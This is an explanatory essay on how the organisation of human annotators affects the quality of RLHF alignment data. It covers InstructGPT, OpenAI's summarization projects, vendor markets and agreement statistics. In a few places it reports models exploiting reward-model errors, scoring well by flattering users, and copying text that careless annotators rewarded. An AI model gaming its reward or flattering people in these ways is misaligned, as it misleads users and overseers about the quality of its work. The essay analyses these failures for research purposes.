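# Does the organization of human annotation labor determine the quality of alignment training data?

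## How human judgments become training data, and who supplies them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next word in a vast body of text. Because this alone does not make a model follow instructions, tell the truth or refuse dangerous requests, developers train it further. For much of this later training, they rely on annotators, people who write example answers and judge the answers a model produces. These examples and judgments become training data for alignment, the effort to make a model act as its developers and users intend.

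Developers can find annotators by posting small tasks on an open marketplace, buying data from a specialist company, or picking and supervising their own team. Researchers and companies disagree about how much this choice matters. Some think close supervision by researchers produces better judgments, while others think good statistical methods can correct for the errors of a cheap crowd. Others think pay and deadlines or the wording of the question matter most, or expect the choice to matter less as AI models supply more of the judgments. All of these positions depend on how training uses annotators' judgments.

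### From one prompt to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The paper's three training steps became the template for what the field calls reinforcement learning from human feedback. In one of its examples, modeled on real requests to OpenAI's systems, a user asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career.

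In the first step, an annotator writes a good answer, called a demonstration, to the career prompt. The developer collects many demonstrations (for about 13,000 prompts in this case) and trains the model to reproduce them.

In the second step, the model produced by the first step generates several answers to a prompt, and an annotator says which is better. For example, the annotator might prefer answer A, which offers five concrete things to try this month, to answer B, which offers five slogans about passion. The record of that choice is a preference comparison. InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine answers at a time for about 33,000 prompts, and each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs. Comparisons are attractive because, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. But a comparison records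 only which answer the annotator judged better, so both answers may be wrong.

The developer then fits a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score r. The link between scores and human choices is a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any gap in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5, the gap is 1, and the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is σ(1), or about 73%. Equal scores would give 50%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of a penalty, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), over all comparisons. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator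 chose B. Adding 10 to every score would change no prediction, because only the gaps matter. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point so that their annotators' demonstrations scored zero on average.

The third step needs no annotators. The model answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. InstructGPT's training maximized the score minus a penalty, β log(p_new / p_old), where p_new is the probability the model now gives to its answer and p_old is the probability it gave after the first step. The penalty keeps the model near its starting point, because a model trained to maximize the score alone ends up exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the improved model's answers and repeat the process.

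A reward model gives each answer one score, regardless of who is judging. If an annotator misclicks, or two annotators have opposite tastes, the contradictory records largely cancel out in a big dataset. But if most annotators lean the same way, say toward longer answers, that preference remains in the data. The reward model then scores longer answers higher, and the third step trains the language model to produce them.

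More records do not always mean more information. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs from their rankings into one dataset, as though each were a separate observation, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning it matched its training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. Pairs from one person's ranking overlap heavily, so they fixed the problem by processing each ranking as a unit. Overlap between different people's judgments is harder to see and fix.

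### Three labels and six choices

A crowd platform is an open marketplace where workers pick up short tasks and have little continuing contact with the requesters who post them. Amazon Mechanical Turk is the standard example. *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 article in The Verge by Dzieza and Field, recounts how thousands of people there labeled pictures of dogs and cats for pennies, producing datasets that helped prove in the early 2010s that machine learning worked. A vendor is a company that recruits, pays and checks annotators and sells the finished data or their labor. With an in-house team, the developer employs or contracts annotators directly and selects, instructs and checks them itself.

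Developers that buy data from a vendor help shape it as it is produced. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract, worth around $500,000. Buyer and vendor first agree on instructions, often a long document full of corner cases. Data then arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks. The early batches are for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of them. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. The comparisons must also use answers from the developer's current family of models, so a batch that arrives late or does not fit the buyer's software can become outdated before it is used. Buyers must book annotators who are in demand, such as those who can judge mathematics or code, weeks ahead.

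The table below shows the usual pattern under each label. A gold question, in the fourth row, is an item with a known answer, mixed into the work to estimate an annotator's accuracy.

| Choice | Crowd platform | Vendor | In-house team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recruits | Workers sign up and choose tasks; the requester may set entry conditions | The vendor, sometimes through a recruiter or another vendor | The developer, often with its own test |
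| Who writes the instructions | The requester | Developer and vendor together | The developer's researchers |
| Pay | By the piece | By the hour or by the piece | Salary or hourly rate |
| Who checks the work | The requester, mostly with gold questions and repeated judgments | The vendor's reviewers, then the developer | The developer's researchers |
| How long people stay | From one task to many, as they please | Often one project | Months or longer |
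| Questions to the researchers | Seldom | Usually only to the vendor's reviewers or managers | Yes |

Actual projects combine features from different columns. InstructGPT's annotators came through a freelance marketplace and the vendor Scale AI, but OpenAI's researchers tested them, wrote their instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Direct management is a useful name for this arrangement, in which the developer's own researchers select, instruct and check the annotators, whoever formally employs them.

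A 2026 feature by Dzieza, which 科技迷M (2026) gives in Chinese in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, describes another vendor project. An unemployed writer, under the pseudonym Katya, followed one company's job advertisement to the website of another, the vendor Mercor, where an AI system interviewed her. She joined a chat channel in which several hundred people were writing prompts, ideal answers to them, and lists of what made the answers ideal. Each task took hours, and reviewers then checked the results. Managers called the customer only "the client", and nobody told her what the project was for. It stopped two days after she started. Katya and InstructGPT's annotators would both count as "vendor-supplied" in a simple classification, although almost everything that might affect their judgment differed.

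Pay varies just as much among vendors. Surge AI, one of the largest, paid around $30 an hour according to Dzieza and Field. In *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, an annotator for Invisible Technologies, another vendor, told the Reuters Institute that she earned more when she finished more tasks. Tenure can be very short. In an essay excerpted by Longreads, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler counts seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. Workers with questions waited in a video-call queue to reach a reviewer. Vendors also hire from one another, as when Scale asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers in early 2024. Some vendors run their own platforms that work much like crowd marketplaces, such as Scale's Remotasks.

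This complicates any comparison of labor sources. When an experiment finds vendor data better than crowd data, the two sources probably differed on several rows of the table, so a developer cannot tell from the result which difference to pay for.

### What "quality" can mean

The most common measure is the agreement rate, or how often two people give the same judgment on the same item. Among InstructGPT's main annotators, it was about 73%. Measuring it costs extra because at least two people must judge the same items. For this reason, most of InstructGPT's comparisons received only one person's judgment.

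A raw agreement rate is hard to read without knowing how much agreement luck would produce. Say two annotators mark 100 answers as safe or unsafe. Both mark 84 of them safe and 4 unsafe, and they split on the other 12, with each calling 6 of those safe. They agree on 88%. But each marked 90 answers safe, and two people who did that at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the available room above chance the annotators actually filled:

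κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For a forced choice between two answers in random order, chance agreement is 50%, so an agreement rate of 73% gives a kappa of 0.46. Here, the lower raw agreement rate is the better result after correcting for chance.

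Validity is how well the recorded judgments match what the developer meant to measure, and neither the agreement rate nor kappa measures it. Suppose annotators have to choose the more accurate answer in each of 100 pairs. Two hurried annotators always pick the longer answer, which is the more accurate one in 60 pairs. Their agreement rate is 100% and their kappa is 1, but they are right only 60% of the time. Two careful annotators check the facts, and each is right 80% of the time. Their errors are independent, so they agree on only 68% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and a manager who hired on agreement would keep the less accurate annotators.

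The same example shows the effect of correlated errors, which are mistakes that annotators tend to make together. Adding a third careful annotator and taking the majority vote raises accuracy from 80% to about 90%. When the annotators all go by length, the majority vote stays at 60% accuracy, whether there are three of them or three hundred. Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size, the number of independent judgments that would be as informative as the correlated ones collected, which is one for the annotators who go by length.

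Real annotators do share habits of this kind. Lambert lists preferences for long answers, certain formatting, and answers that flatter or agree with the user, as well as undue weight on an answer's opening words. The preferences for length and formatting are comparatively easy to detect and correct in training. The preference for flattery is harder to correct, since few developers would think to mention it in their instructions. Instructions can also introduce a shared error. OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the finished model answered that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the instruction partly caused this. If so, the annotators did what OpenAI asked, and measuring their agreement would not have exposed the problem.

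InstructGPT gives another reason to be cautious about agreement rates. OpenAI hired a second group of annotators from the same vendors without giving them the screening test, and they agreed with one another 77% of the time, more than the screened annotators did. The screened group may have noticed distinctions that the others missed, or the test may have selected for something unrelated to consistency. We can't tell from the agreement rates which group judged better. Whether a judgment is valid also depends on what the developer wants annotators to prioritize, which may change. OpenAI asked its annotators to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same judgment could be right in one phase and wrong in the other.

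Drift is a change over time in how annotators judge the same kind of item. If agreement falls in the fifth week of a contract, the annotators may be tired or new people may have joined. The model may also have improved so much that its answers are harder to tell apart, in which case the annotators' standards haven't changed. To distinguish these explanations, a developer has to mix old items in with new ones and check whether annotators still judge them as before.

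Finally, data can be judged by the performance of the trained model. This is the most relevant measure, because better performance is what developers are paying for, but it is also the slowest, and it mixes the effect of the data with that of everything else in training. It can also miss errors that the annotators share. Annotators preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time, but many of them had also produced the training data. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the second group, which preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. They also split their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of annotators in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the group left out with 69.6%. The results are good evidence that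 the model was not fitted to the quirks of a few individuals, but weaker evidence against errors that everyone shared, since all of the judges were hired through the same channels.

### The market in late 2026

Most of the large suppliers of human data are vendors, and their relative positions have shifted quickly. Vinn and Hu (2025) reported for Reuters that Surge took in more than $1 billion in 2024 and Scale took in $870 million. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion and hired its founder. SiliconANGLE (2025) wrote that customers reportedly stopped working with Scale after the deal. Competing AI developers did not want to buy from a firm that a rival half owned. Some came back, and by September 2025 Scale's interim chief executive was again naming Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI as customers.

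Mercor, which began in 2023 as a recruiting service for software engineers, gained most visibly. In November 2026, its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that it had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, double the previous year's. Snorkel AI, which made annotation software before it sold human data, raised $350 million at a $3.5 billion valuation in September, according to *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Handshake, Turing, Labelbox and Invisible compete for the same business.

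Dzieza and Field write that about five companies account for the vast majority of spending on training data, which investors and insiders put at over $10 billion in 2025. Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of it came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. Mercor has told investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Developers also buy from several vendors at once, so competing models may be trained partly on data from overlapping pools of people, and a single model may use data produced under several labor arrangements.

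The people in those pools have changed as well. Early chatbot training relied largely on generalists who rated answers. Their ratings were a crude signal, since a model could score well by telling users they had made an excellent point, and developers turned to lawyers, doctors, consultants and engineers. According to an excerpt from Dzieza's 2026 feature posted on beSpacific, Scale advertises more than 700,000 people with degrees, and Surge advertises Supreme Court litigators. Foody claims that Mercor's network has more than five million experts, though according to the feature about 30,000 people work on its platform in a typical week.

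Many of these professionals write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring an answer. In one that OpenAI published for a medical benchmark, an answer to a question about an unresponsive neighbor earns credit for advice to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and the rubric has 16 further criteria. A single rubric can take ten hours or more to write, and people in the industry say developers order tens or hundreds of thousands of them for one training run. Developers still buy ratings too, Surge's founder told Dzieza and Field. A careless preference comparison spoils only one record, but a rubric that omits an important criterion affects every answer scored with it, however consistently the scoring is done.

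Developers publish little about any of this. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, used ten questions to assess the public documentation of six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen), covering releases up to August 2025. The documents mostly disclosed the form of the annotation task, such as whether people compared answers or edited them. They gave limited detail on how developers selected and trained annotators or how annotators' backgrounds might affect the data, and those for recent releases left out how developers had collected human feedback. As of 2026, Lambert knew of no open model whose makers had released all of its human preference data together with the methods for collecting it. Journalists' interviews with annotators provide some of the missing information, but they seldom connect a labor arrangement to a particular model, because annotators in Katya's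 position do not know whose model they are training.

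## The case for direct management by the developer

Some developers hold that good data come from a close working relationship between researchers and annotators. In their view, researchers should first do the annotation task themselves to learn where it is hard. They should then choose annotators whose judgments match their own, pay them by the hour so that nobody gains by rushing, and talk with them often enough to settle cases that the written instructions don't cover. Annotators can only apply a standard that somebody has explained to them, and it is harder to explain a standard through a vendor.

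OpenAI's researchers came to favor direct management after a failure in an earlier project. When OpenAI announced a 2020 project on summarizing Reddit posts, it explained that annotators in the earlier project had often given high ratings to summaries the researchers thought were average, and that this had made the trained models worse. For the new project, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and managed them itself. The two projects shared several researchers and drew on the same collection of Reddit posts, so together they are the best evidence for direct management.

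### What happened under the vendor's quality control

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles and to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. For each text, an annotator picked the best of four candidate outputs. Scale AI supplied the annotators and checked their work. The researchers sent Scale short instructions and about 100 comparisons they had judged themselves, and for each new item Scale's software returned the number of the output the annotator had picked.

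Scale first taught the task to a few annotators it trusted. Items on which several of them agreed became gold questions. Scale mixed these into the work of a larger group of freelancers and removed those who did badly on them. It sometimes compared answers with the researchers' own, but only on a few items. The gold questions therefore test whether a freelancer agrees with the trusted annotators. If those annotators have misunderstood what the researchers want, the test will favor freelancers who share the misunderstanding.

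Collecting judgments during training made their quality harder to check. The researchers wanted annotators to judge the model's outputs while it was still training, which they called online data collection. Their system always kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for annotators and retrained the reward model 19 times during training. Scale had to change its usual checks to return answers fast enough, and some bad work entered training before anyone caught it.

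The researchers measured agreement only after collecting the data. They took 100 items that five annotators had each judged, and two researchers judged the same items. The figures below show how often two people picked the same one of four outputs.

| Who is compared | Cheerful continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two random choices | 25% | 25% |
| Annotators with each other | 38% | 46% |
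| Researcher with annotator | 44% | 38% |
| Researchers with each other | 62% | 61% |

The agreement rates in the table suggest that the annotators judged summaries by a standard of their own. If they had aimed at the same thing as the researchers, only less carefully, a researcher and an annotator should agree more often than two annotators do and less often than two researchers do. The cheerful continuations fit this pattern. For the summaries, however, a researcher and an annotator agreed less often than two researchers or two annotators did. The sample was small, and the figures involving researchers have a margin of error of about five points either way, so the table alone would be weak evidence, but the trained model's behavior strengthens it.

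Ziegler and colleagues had hoped for a model that would summarize texts in new words, but their trained model was a "smart copier" that lifted whole sentences from the original 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Annotators preferred its summaries to ones written by people for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. They also preferred a much cruder baseline, which repeated the first three sentences of the text, to the trained model for 55% of the posts and 60% of the articles.

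The instructions help to explain this. In the instructions for Reddit posts, a good summary is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own, and a bad one includes information missing from the text. They did not mention copying, which is the safest way to be accurate. The researchers checked 30 of the model's summaries from each source, and 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries made only claims that the original supported. For a model trained to imitate human-written summaries, the counts were 8 and 19. That model often swapped people's names or ran separate sentences together, so an annotator who chose the copied version over a garbled paraphrase was following the instructions.

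The researchers thought accuracy alone could not explain why copied text also beat summaries written by people. They suspected that annotators were working quickly by checking little more than whether each sentence appeared in the post.

Several features of the project hid the habit. Scale ran the quality checks and did not show customers their details. The people who evaluated the finished model came from the same source as those who had trained it and followed the same instructions, so a model that had learned their habits was bound to score well. The researchers looked at outputs themselves during the project, but they did not yet know how much their own choices differed from the annotators'. They later said the online schedule had made quality control so difficult that they failed to notice and penalize the copying.

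### How the researchers took over

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) made two changes to improve the data. They dropped online collection and sent annotators large batches of comparisons between rounds of training. They also took over managing the annotators, and their management grew stricter as the project went on.

Direct management began before the researchers hired most of the annotators. The researchers compared many summaries themselves, had a handful of annotators do the same, and discussed the disagreements. After that, they wrote instructions for everyone else, listing six qualities in rough order of importance, from whether the summary captured the essence of the post to whether it matched the post's style. They also explained Reddit slang and acknowledged that no fixed rule could settle every trade-off. Annotators would learn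 the rest through practice and feedback.

During a paid training period, new annotators all judged the same set of summaries. For some pairs, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the annotators who were fast enough and agreed with their choices often enough, and paid them by the hour regardless of how many comparisons they finished.

For the main work, the researchers built their own website. Before they could see the Reddit post, annotators wrote a "naive interpretation" of each summary, a note on what it seemed to mean on its own. This step revealed omissions, such as who did what, that can be easy to miss after reading the whole story. Annotators then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confidently they preferred one summary to the other.

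Between 10% and 20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could find disagreements and show them to the annotators involved. The researchers also occasionally judged items themselves to check how often each annotator agreed with them. Annotators could raise hard cases in a shared chat room, come to office hours, or talk to a researcher on a video call. The researchers kept good annotators for the whole project and fired the weakest. They repeated one kind of comparison in most batches to watch for drift.

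Annotators agreed with researchers on 77% (±2 points) of the pairs that both groups judged, while researchers agreed with each other 73% (±4 points) of the time. By this measure, annotators matched a researcher's judgment about as well as other researchers did.

The 77% figure is favorable because it describes pairs of summaries from a single model. Stiennon and colleagues estimated the rate at 73% averaged over all the training data, ranging from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Researchers disagreed on hard pairs too. They agreed with each other only about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same highly trained model. After they discussed a comparison, their agreement rose to about 95%. Supporters of direct management can cite this as evidence of how much discussion helps, although two people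 who have just discussed a case are no longer giving independent judgments.

### How much agreement improved

The rise from 38% to 77% exaggerates the improvement. Random choices agree a quarter of the time when there are four options and half the time when there are two. Cohen's kappa, which gives agreement as a share of the room above chance, puts the two projects on a more similar footing:

2019: κ = (0.38 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.17

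2020: κ = (0.77 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.54

The next table applies the same correction to the other pairs of people. For agreement between annotators in 2020, it uses the rate for the same kind of summaries as the 77% figure.

| Who is compared | 2019, agreement | 2019, kappa | 2020, agreement | 2020, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher with annotator | 38% | 0.17 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Annotators with each other | 46% | 0.28 | 69% | 0.37 |
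| Researchers with each other | 61% | 0.48 | 73% | 0.46 |

Even after this correction, the comparison is rough, because choosing the best of four is a different task from choosing between two. For example, suppose two careful judges see four summaries, two good and two bad. They can always tell good from bad, but they see no difference between the two good summaries or between the two bad ones, so they choose between those at random. If they pick the best of the four, they agree half the time, which gives a kappa of 0.33. If they instead compare the summaries two at a time, they always agree on the four pairs that mix good with bad and agree half the time on the other two pairs. Their overall agreement is then 83%, which gives a kappa of 0.67, twice as high only because the task changed.

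Other differences could have raised the 2020 figure. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons in which either person expressed indifference, presumably the ones where people would have disagreed most. The summaries came from a different model, and the researchers had filtered the Reddit posts more strictly.

The last row of the table provides a partial check on whether two-way choices or easier material inflated agreement. If they had, the researchers' agreement with each other should have risen too, but it hardly changed, going from 0.48 to 0.46. Annotators agreed with researchers much less than researchers agreed with each other in 2019, but at least as much in 2020. The exact size of this gain is uncertain because only two researchers judged 100 items in 2019, but it is too large to dismiss as a product of the format. Even the lower 2020 estimate of 73%, which covers all the training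 data, gives a kappa of 0.46.

In the 2020 column, researchers and annotators agreed with each other more often than members of either group agreed among themselves. That is more than one would expect even if everyone shared a single standard. Chance may explain some of this. The researchers may also have judged more items alongside the better annotators, or judged pairs that happened to be clearer.

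### Did the annotators stop favoring copied text?

A better test of management is whether it fixed the specific fault of 2019. On news articles, the managed annotators again preferred the first three sentences of an article to the human-written summary. To find out why, Stiennon and colleagues took the 20 comparisons, out of 143, in which an annotator had rated the opening sentences at least three points higher on a seven-point scale, and read the annotators' explanations. In 13 of the 20, the human-written summary left out a key point of the article, and in 10 it contained information that the article did not. News sites had probably written these "summaries" as highlights for readers who had already seen the headline. Stiennon and colleagues concluded that the annotators' judgments were reasonable. Some of what looked like carelessness in 2019 may therefore have been a fair judgment of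 poor reference summaries.

Reddit posts give clearer evidence of change. In 2019, annotators preferred a post's first three sentences to the human-written summary 97% of the time. In 2020, simple copying methods did poorly with annotators. Part of the shift may be due to better human-written summaries, since the researchers had removed very short ones, which they found were usually bad. Still, the annotators no longer favored copied text more than the researchers did. When choosing between two summaries from the same model, annotators picked the one that copied more in 58% of cases, while the researchers picked it in 62%, plus or minus four points. The researchers' own standard evidently included a mild preference for copying, presumably because copied text tends to be accurate.

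The models also copied less, but direct management was only part of the reason. In 2020 the researchers started from a model they had trained on human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues had tried the same starting point in one of their 2019 experiments, while Scale was still in charge of quality, and the share of copied sentences on Reddit fell from 71% to 6%. Yet the 2019 annotators preferred the model that copied more on 80% of the posts. A developer who looked only at how much the second model copied would have thought the problem was solved, even though the annotators still favored copying.

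### What the comparison can and cannot credit to management

The management changed more than the supplier did between the two projects. Scale supplied annotators to both, though Stiennon and colleagues also recruited through the freelance marketplace Upwork and another vendor, Lionbridge. This overlap counts against the idea that vendor-supplied annotators are simply worse. The evidence is not conclusive, because Stiennon and colleagues do not give agreement rates by supplier, and Scale may have sent different people to each project.

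"Management" also covers several changes that the researchers did not test separately. Between the two projects, they lengthened the instructions, slowed the schedule, introduced the naive interpretations, moved from four options to two, and began selecting and correcting annotators by comparing their judgments with the researchers' own. Ziegler and colleagues had drawn a narrower lesson from the 2019 failure. They planned to collect data in batches, with a more relaxed deadline, and suggested asking less ambiguous questions, such as what is wrong with a summary. A vendor could do both while still managing the annotators itself.

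The worst flaw of the 2019 arrangement was arguably that its gold questions rested mainly on agreement among annotators. A vendor could also have fixed this by asking the researchers for several hundred answers and using those instead. A vendor would find it harder to explain why the researchers preferred one summary to another, especially in cases that nobody had foreseen when writing the instructions. If direct management has an advantage that a developer cannot easily buy from a vendor, it is probably access to these explanations. The two projects are consistent with this but do not show how much of the improvement came from such explanations.

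OpenAI kept the arrangement anyway. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) again employed many of the same annotators by the hour, this time to help train a model that summarizes whole novels. A second annotator often criticized the first one's work in detail, and the first could reply. For the final test, two annotators read each of 40 recent books, which took more than 12 hours per book on average, and then rated the models' summaries. The annotators agreed nearly 80% of the time on which summaries were better. Few people would be likely to read so thoroughly for a small fee per rating. But the study had no comparison group working under other conditions, so the agreement rate shows that the method can work, not that it works better than the alternatives.

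### Awkward results from InstructGPT

InstructGPT came from the same line of research and was managed in a similar way, but two of its results are harder to reconcile with this view. Ouyang and colleagues screened candidate annotators by checking how often they agreed with researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking model answers. They also graded the answers that candidates wrote to delicate prompts and asked which topics and cultural groups each candidate felt able to judge. The rough cutoffs were 75% agreement with the researchers and a writing score of six out of seven, although the final choice was subjective.

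Yet members of the unscreened second group agreed with one another more often than members of the screened group did (77.3% versus 72.6%). Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If selection by researchers makes judgments more reliable, we would expect the screened group to agree more often.

The simplest reply from defenders of direct management is that annotators can agree with one another without their labels being valid. The screening selected people who agreed with the researchers, but Ouyang and colleagues do not report how often either group of annotators agreed with the researchers once the work began. The last screening question may even have lowered agreement among the annotators on purpose, because OpenAI wanted a team that could collectively recognize what different groups find offensive.

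The two groups may also have judged different items. Only the screened group produced training data, and much of its work was ranking several answers from similar models. The unscreened group took part in evaluations, which might compare an answer from GPT-3 with a far better one from InstructGPT. In the Reddit project, agreement varied by about 20 points with the combined effect of the pair's difficulty and the annotator's skill, so a modest difference in difficulty could produce a five-point gap. OpenAI's change of priorities between training and the final evaluation may also have contributed.

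These replies are plausible, but the published figures still don't show that screening improved the judgments. The result doesn't count against the other parts of direct management, because the annotators who skipped the screening test still worked for OpenAI's researchers on a task those researchers had designed. At most, it suggests that instructions and supervision matter more than picking the right people.

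The small gap in the five-group test is also hard to reconcile with the idea that developers need to search for exceptional individuals. Reward models reached 69.6% accuracy on annotators left out of training and 72.4% on the rest. Two annotators agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, so the models predicted the choices of annotators left out of training almost as well as a fellow annotator would have. Apparently it mattered little which of these annotators supplied the data.

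The small gap is easier to reconcile with the rest of the view. All five groups had passed the same screening, read the same instructions and asked questions in the same chat room. Close management is supposed to make annotators interchangeable, so a supporter would have predicted a small gap. But a critic who believes that most people judge these answers similarly, however they are managed, would have predicted it too. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would have had to train a reward model on judgments from people it had not managed and test the model on the researchers' own choices.

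### Whose judgment sets the standard

The evidence from the Reddit project depends on Stiennon and colleagues defining a good summary as one that was good in their own judgment. They hired annotators because they could not do enough comparisons themselves. Under that definition, agreement with the researchers directly measures validity, and management that raises agreement makes the data better.

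For many other tasks, the researchers have no such authority. Stiennon and colleagues warned that where people disagree about how a model should behave, it is probably wrong to treat researchers' judgments as the gold standard. They proposed that people from the groups a model affects should help define good behavior and work as annotators. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT had learned the preferences of OpenAI's researchers as well as those of its annotators, because the researchers wrote the instructions and decided the borderline cases. Researchers who work closely with annotators pass on their mistakes and blind spots as efficiently as their good judgment. For example, OpenAI's researchers directly instructed annotators to reward expressions of uncertainty, and this may have taught InstructGPT to hedge on simple questions, such as what happens when a cannonball is fired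 at a pumpkin.

Direct management also takes a lot of time. The Reddit project took thousands of hours of annotators' time and, by the researchers' account, a significant amount of their own, for about 65,000 comparisons. Only one annotator judged most of these, although a majority vote of three would have matched the researchers more often. Dropping the annotators who agreed least with the researchers did not improve the reward model. For InstructGPT, OpenAI kept the team to about 40 people because it is easier to stay in close contact with a small group working full-time. A developer that needs thousands of annotators cannot have its researchers talk through disagreements with each of them, and would have to delegate much of the contact that supporters of direct management consider essential.

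## The case that statistics can make a cheap crowd good enough

A rival view is that a developer can buy several quick judgments of each item from strangers and combine them, instead of having researchers choose and coach a small team. Some of the strangers will be careless or confused, but if their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will usually be right. The developer can also measure how often each person is wrong and give more weight to the judgments of the more accurate people. If this works, a crowd platform and an in-house team differ mainly in how many judgments they need to reach a given accuracy, and a developer can choose between them on price.

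### What a majority vote adds

Suppose annotators have to decide whether an answer is safe. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

A majority of five is right when five, four or three of them are:

0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309 = 0.837

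Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give the general formula for any odd number of annotators, which adds up the chances of every outcome with more right votes than wrong ones. It produces these figures:

| Each annotator is right | 3 votes | 5 votes | 15 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 35.2% | 31.7% | 21.3% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 78.7% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 95.0% |
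| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | over 99.9% |

A majority vote of three annotators who are each right 70% of the time is about as accurate as one annotator who is right 78% of the time, so a developer should be willing to pay up to three times as much for the better annotator. Voting helps little when annotators are barely better than a coin toss, and it lowers accuracy when they are usually wrong.

Counting every vote equally can also make a group less accurate than its best annotator. If three people are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, their majority is right 78.8% of the time.

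### How many non-experts match an expert?

In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) chose five language tasks that experts had already done and bought ten judgments of every item on Mechanical Turk. The 21,690 judgments cost $25.82 in total.

In the most detailed comparison, people rated 100 news headlines from 0 to 100 for each of six emotions. Snow and colleagues measured how closely each person's ratings followed those of the experts, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. An expert's ratings had an average correlation of 0.58 with those of the other experts, compared with 0.42 for a single non-expert's. Averaging the ratings of four non-experts raised the correlation to 0.59, and averaging ten raised it to 0.67. Matching an expert took two non-experts for anger, disgust and sadness and nine for surprise, while ten were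 not enough for fear.

Another task was to pick the meaning of the word "president" in 177 passages. The annotators' majority answer differed from the experts' key only once, on a sentence about the Egyptian president. The key wrongly listed him as the head of a company, while nine of the ten annotators chose the correct meaning.

These tasks were well suited to a crowd. Each took seconds, needed only a number or a choice from a short list, and required little more than ordinary reading, which made it much easier than judging a long answer about tax law.

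Another result is more relevant to alignment data, where an item often gets a single judgment. Snow and colleagues trained simple programs to predict seven scores for new headlines (six emotions and an overall positive-or-negative rating). For five of the seven, a program trained on one non-expert judgment per headline did better than one trained on a single expert's judgments. They suggested that one expert's leanings affect the whole dataset, whereas a crowd's judgments mix the leanings of several people. Both predicted poorly, with average correlations of 0.14 and 0.12, so this is only weak evidence that variety among annotators can make up for a lack of skill.

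### Using gold questions to weight votes

A developer who knows how accurate each annotator is can do better than counting votes equally. If errors are independent and each annotator is equally reliable on both kinds of item, the best weight for a vote is

log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

An annotator who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is right less often gets a negative weight, so their vote for "safe" counts as evidence for "unsafe". For the three annotators above, the weights are about 0.41, 0.85 and 1.39. The best annotator outweighs the other two together, so the weighted vote always matches that annotator's vote and is right 80% of the time.

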